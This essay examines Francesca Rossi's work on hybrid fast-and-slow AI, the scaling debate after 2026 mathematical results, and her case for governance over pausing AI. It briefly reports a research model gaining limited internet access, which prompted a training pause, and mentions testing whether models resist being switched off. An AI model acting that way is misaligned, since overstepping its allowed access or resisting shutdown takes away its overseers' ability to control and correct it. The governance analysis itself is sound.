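Rossi has worked on such a combination for years. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Grady Booch, Rossi and colleagues took up the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They proposed that machines might gain some missing human abilities, such as adaptability and common sense, by having both. In later papers the group turned the proposal into a working design, which goes through these steps:

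1. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience and states how confident it is.
2. A supervising module, which the researchers call metacognitive, compares that confidence with the solver's record on similar problems. If the answer looks good enough, or no time is left, the system uses it.
3. Otherwise the module estimates how much better a slow solver would do and what the extra time would cost.
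4. If the gain is worth the cost, the slow solver works through the problem by explicit reasoning or search. The system stores the result, which gives the fast solver more experience for next time.

In a simplified example, the module estimates that the fast answer will score 0.7 out of 1 and a slow answer 0.9. If the penalty for the delay is 0.1, the slow answer is worth 0.8, so the module calls the slow solver. If the penalty is 0.3, the slow answer is worth only 0.6, so the module keeps the fast one.

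In 2022, Marianna Ganapini, Rossi and colleagues tested the design on an agent that had to cross a grid while respecting constraints. The agent relied on slow thinking at first and moved to fast thinking as it gained experience, and the combination improved both its decisions and its use of resources. A grid is a very limited test, however. The module switches to slow thinking when confidence is low, which is a bigger weakness with language models because they often make things up with high confidence. In the version Rossi described to Brodsky, a symbolic component checks whether the language model's answer makes logical sense. This would catch confident errors, provided someone has written rules that cover the question.

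Other researchers have found benefits from hybrids. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao at MIT on questions about objects in a picture, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A pure neural network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and a hybrid needed a tenth as many. Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland thinks the field most needs better metacognition, which Rossi's group chose to work on. Colelough says that a supervisor able to work in any domain "would be AGI for me".

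Richard Sutton, who won the Turing award for 2024, disagrees. In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" he argued that methods built on human insight have repeatedly lost to general methods with more data and computing power, and he told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake". Mao's result doesn't refute him, because spatial relations are easy to write as rules, unlike most of what people know. More than 60% of AAAI's respondents nevertheless thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. It is hard to know what they meant, since there is no obvious way to measure that share.

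### The finding on scaling after the results of 2026

Rossi later moderated a video discussion of AGI with Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Russell, which AIhub posted that December in *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). AIhub's notice reports no change of view. The discussion may date from June, because UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) had announced a webinar with the same four people for that month. According to AIhub, the speakers in another discussion considered why AI models should not imitate human reasoning. That challenges the idea behind fast-and-slow systems, though a hybrid could be useful even if people don't think that way.

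Events have tested the finding more severely than the panel did. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean followed within a day.

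Rossi's statement that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks" now needs heavy qualification, and Russell's description of the gains as incremental is even less accurate now. But the proofs don't settle the survey's question. Mathematics is only one field, and it is unusually well suited to training AI because a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

They also fit Rossi's proposed solution better than her account of the problem. A learned model produces a proof and Lean, a purely symbolic system, verifies it, which is close to the division of labour she described to Brodsky. But the learned model does the harder part, which is finding the proof.

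Whether these results count against the 76% depends on what "current approaches" included. Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement, rewarding correct answers, so that they learn to work through a problem at length before replying. They should count as current approaches, even if some respondents had not caught up with them, because they are still neural networks that improve with more computing power. They were also available while the panel was at work. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and the panel's own chapter on reasoning cites R1, a competing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These dates weaken the argument that reasoning models were a new method and that respondents had doubted only larger versions of the older models. It is unclear from the 2026 results, however, how much of the progress came from scale and how much from new ideas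 in training.

Some people now say that AGI is here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes as a technical term whose meaning has slipped. Huang and Brockman were praising GPT-6 Astra, which had done well on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The panel had listed memory among the missing abilities. The gap between the scores suggests that memory matters and that engineers can supply a useful form of it from outside the model.

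The best support for the sceptics comes from tests on ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks come from a single organisation with demanding standards, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks should manage more of these tasks.

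Rossi's contrast between Olympiad problems and school arithmetic therefore still holds in a different form, since models can prove a conjecture that was open for decades but cannot yet replace a research analyst. Epoch's results show that AGI in that broad sense had not arrived by November 2026, but they cannot confirm the prediction by 76% of respondents that more scaling will fail to produce it.

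## The case for governance over a pause

Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go, but companies and governments still have to decide how fast to let it proceed. Some researchers want to slow or pause the training of the most capable models. Rossi would rather strengthen AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company rules and tests that direct how people build and use AI.

### The statements of spring 2023

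The dispute goes back to the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

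The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, and the count in *FLI Open Letters* later reached 31,810.

Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI published a milder statement in April. Rossi's name comes first only because the list starts with the sitting president and works back through her predecessors. The signatories praised AI's uses in medicine, weather forecasting and materials science, and acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy, malicious users and effects on jobs. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications", and asked companies to give university researchers access to their models. They supported the study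 of "longer-term effects" but did not mention a pause, extinction or loss of control. They signed as individuals, so the statement is not AAAI or IBM policy.

The third statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. It is one sentence long and begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. The statement proposes no policy, so a person could sign it and still oppose a pause.

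Rossi is not among the prominent signatories that FLI highlighted for the pause letter. FLI highlighted Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI, so it would probably have highlighted Rossi, the current president, had she signed. She is also not among the first 50 names under the extinction statement, but this is weaker evidence that she did not sign because the full list is much longer. Neither list shows why her name is missing.

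Several people close to her did sign the pause letter, including Joshua Greene, her co-author on ethical principles, and Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who later chaired the ethics and safety chapter for her AAAI panel. Grady Booch, her co-author on fast and slow thinking, signed as an IBM Fellow, so working for IBM did not rule out signing. Selman signed both the pause letter and the AAAI statement, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed both the AAAI statement and the one on extinction. People could therefore sign the AAAI statement while being much more alarmed than its wording conveys.

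### Regulating products but not research

Rossi gave her own reasons in February 2024 at the World AI Cannes Festival, in a debate titled "Should we slow down research on AI?" Her opponent was Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy. An older World Economic Forum biography lists Rossi as a member of FLI's scientific advisory board.

Wodecki (2024) reports in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that Brakel argued humanity already handles some technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research. Rossi objected to the nuclear comparison, saying that nuclear weapons are one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. She also said that a frightening analogy must share some basic elements with what it describes.

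She was right that AI is not a weapon. But governments act on nuclear technology before anyone has built a bomb. They inspect uranium enrichment, which can supply either a power station or a warhead, because it may be too late to act once someone has chosen the warhead. Training a very capable model is more like enriching uranium than building a bomb, and FLI wanted to control that stage.

Rossi and Yann LeCun, who was also on the panel, accepted regulation of products and deployments but opposed restrictions on research because they could hold back work on making AI safer. Research, Rossi said, "is a tool to mitigate the risk of AI". This would be a very good argument against a ban on all AI research, but it is weaker against FLI's letter, whose signatories wanted more safety research and would have left researchers free to study GPT-4 and everything smaller. To make it work against the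 letter, Rossi would need to add that some dangers only appear in models more capable than those researchers already have, which may be true but is also a reason to be careful about building such models.

LeCun complained that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms. Brakel answered that European and American policymakers had dealt with both, citing President Biden's executive order, which addressed bias and housing as well as systems above a certain level of computing power.

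IBM's policy makes much the same distinction as Rossi did. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, then Rossi's co-chair on IBM's ethics board, urged a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI according to the risk of each use. At the same hearing Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for the most capable models. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly opposed licensing that September. He wanted governments to support open innovation and to hold the companies that build and deploy AI accountable for harm. In December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes openly available models.

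Rossi's remarks in Cannes match IBM's policy on the uses of AI. In Wodecki's account, however, LeCun made the case for open source, and neither he nor Rossi discussed licences. The AAAI statement called only for universities to have access to companies' models, which is much less than releasing them to everyone. So it would be a mistake to attribute all of IBM's programme to Rossi. IBM also has a clearer commercial interest in opposing licensing than in opposing a pause. It gives away models of its own, and licences could burden the people who build on them, but in 2023 it had no rival to GPT-4 and would have lost less from a pause than OpenAI.

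### Standards, China and the underrated risks

The idea of a slowdown returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for one. Donald Trump replied that holding back would help China. Amid this debate, Covato (2026) interviewed Rossi for the Italian magazine *Formiche*, in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*.

Covato asked whether rivalry between the United States and China would hinder shared rules. Rossi thought dialogue was difficult but possible because the two countries share some interests. No country wants AI systems that escape control, enable large-scale cyberattacks or destabilise the information environment. She saw most room for agreement on technical matters, such as international standards, testing methods and sharing safety practices, including through the OECD and the United Nations. She said technical standards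 have often crossed political divides because they meet practical needs on both sides. Companies, scientists and civil society can keep talking when governments find it harder.

Here Rossi goes further than IBM's policy of regulating each use of AI according to its risk. A system that escapes control is dangerous whatever its intended use, so the rules have to cover the system itself. She does not say what should happen when a system fails a test. Two countries could agree on how to measure whether a model resists being switched off but disagree about whether to stop training one that does, and without a requirement to stop, the standard would only provide information.

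Asked which risks already exist but get too little attention, Rossi named four:

- Discrimination, because systems that learn from data can reproduce and amplify inequality in employment, credit and health care in ways that are hard to detect.
- Loss of trust in people's ability to establish what is true, which goes beyond any particular piece of disinformation.
- Over-reliance on machines, which can weaken people's capacity to judge, learn and decide. She thought this perhaps the most underrated.
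- An unprepared workforce, because people discuss how many jobs AI will change far more than how to retrain workers and redesign their roles.

Loss of control is missing from this list, but Covato had asked only about present risks, and Rossi had mentioned systems that escape control a moment earlier. The list is therefore not her ranking of all AI risks. Over-reliance also matters for her own programme, because IBM and the European guidelines both depend on human oversight. A loan officer who no longer thinks about the machine's recommendations is not overseeing it, even if the contract gives that officer the final decision.

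Rossi also denied that safety and competitiveness are opposed. She expects the advantage in the coming years to go to whoever builds reliable systems that people can trust, rather than to whoever has the most powerful models. That is plausible for a bank choosing software, since the bank suffers if the software fails. It is less plausible where the harm falls on people who didn't buy the system, or where being a few months ahead brings in most of the customers. In those cases a company can gain by being less careful, and a rule is needed to remove that incentive.

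### Why Rossi thinks a slowdown is impossible

Rossi was blunter on 26 November, at an event that the news agency Adnkronos held at its Rome headquarters. Pulcini (2026), in *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*, reports her as saying that it is impossible to stop or slow a global process. In the fuller text in Zazoom Social News, she added that some may agree to slow down and others may not, and that slowing new capabilities means thinking of them as separate from the governance of the technology.

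These remarks contain two arguments. One is about feasibility:

- AI development is a global process.
- Some of those involved would agree to slow it and others would not.
- Therefore nobody can slow the process as a whole.

The other is about desirability, and its conclusion is implied:

- People who call for slower development of capabilities treat capabilities as separate from governance.
- Developers can instead build governance into the technology as they go.
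- Therefore they should do that and not slow down.

It is worth keeping these apart, because a slowdown could be desirable and impossible, or possible and a bad idea.

The feasibility argument is wrong as a general claim about global processes. The pause letter's signatories pointed to human cloning, changes to the human germline and research that makes viruses more dangerous, all of which societies have restricted. A restriction can slow a practice down even if a few people break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later jailed him, but the practice did not become routine.

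AI is a harder case, though, because the profits and military advantages are much larger. No leading company heeded FLI's 2023 call for a pause, and most respondents to AAAI's survey later opposed halting AGI research.

The difficulty of the case depends on what a country gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a country that slows alone gets 0. If racing alone brings 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and an agreement will fail unless someone enforces it. But suppose racing alone brings only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. If *p* is the probability that the other country slows down, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better if *p* is above one half, so each country only needs to believe that the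 other is more likely than not to comply.

Trump's reply to Amodei fits the version in which racing alone brings 4. Rossi's remark in October that no country wants systems that escape control fits the version in which it brings 2. In that version, inspections and shared tests could raise *p* enough to make a slowdown work, so her own case for standards gives some reason to think a slowdown might be possible. She could reply that standards require much less, since a country can adopt a common test without giving up its lead. That makes standards easier to agree on, but it also means the agreement might not restrain anyone.

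### What the pauses of 2026 showed

OpenAI has since tried pausing on its own. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Five days after this second pause ended, the company posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts, so the pause had not visibly damaged its position.

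One company, then, can pause for a couple of weeks and recover. That falls short of what FLI wanted in 2023, and OpenAI's decision did not bind its competitors. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) describes slowing down as the most widely shared proposal among AI companies for reducing safety risks, but says it is difficult to do voluntarily and without laws.

Antitrust law may even discourage a coordinated slowdown. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A government could grant that exemption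 or impose a slowdown itself. Because the president thinks a slowdown would let China win the AI race, a coordinated one looks unlikely for now, which is a weaker claim than Rossi's and easier to defend.

The pauses pose more of a problem for her argument about whether a pause is desirable. OpenAI ended the autumn with three governance measures in place: frontier training cut off from the live internet, a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The model that prompted the longer pause was still in research, so the product regulation Rossi accepted in Cannes would not have covered it.

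People who wanted a pause in 2023 also saw capabilities and governance as connected. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained that he signed the pause letter because progress had unexpectedly accelerated, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He thought governance had fallen behind, and he wanted time to understand the systems and develop national and international frameworks for protecting the public. Anyone who takes Rossi's idea of integrated governance seriously has to say what should happen when governance falls behind. One natural answer is that development should wait, just as IBM's own board can hold up or refuse a project.

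Other objections to a pause are stronger than the one about separation. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI capabilities might jump suddenly when training resumed, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. If only careful companies paused, careless ones would take the lead. Six months is also an arbitrary length unless someone specifies beforehand what must be in place before training resumes. Tying the pause to a test instead of a date would solve this last problem. The other two are serious, and supporters of a slowdown answer them mainly by calling for limits on computing power and for verification, neither of which exists worldwide.

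Rossi's strongest reply is that governance is useful even when only some developers adopt it. A company that tests its lending software protects its borrowers whether or not other companies do the same, while a company that pauses alone may achieve little besides falling behind its competitors. This argument works well for discrimination, over-reliance and most of the other harms on her list, but not for a system that escapes control. One developer's precautions don't protect the public from another developer's system, so governance would have to include unwilling developers as much as a pause would.
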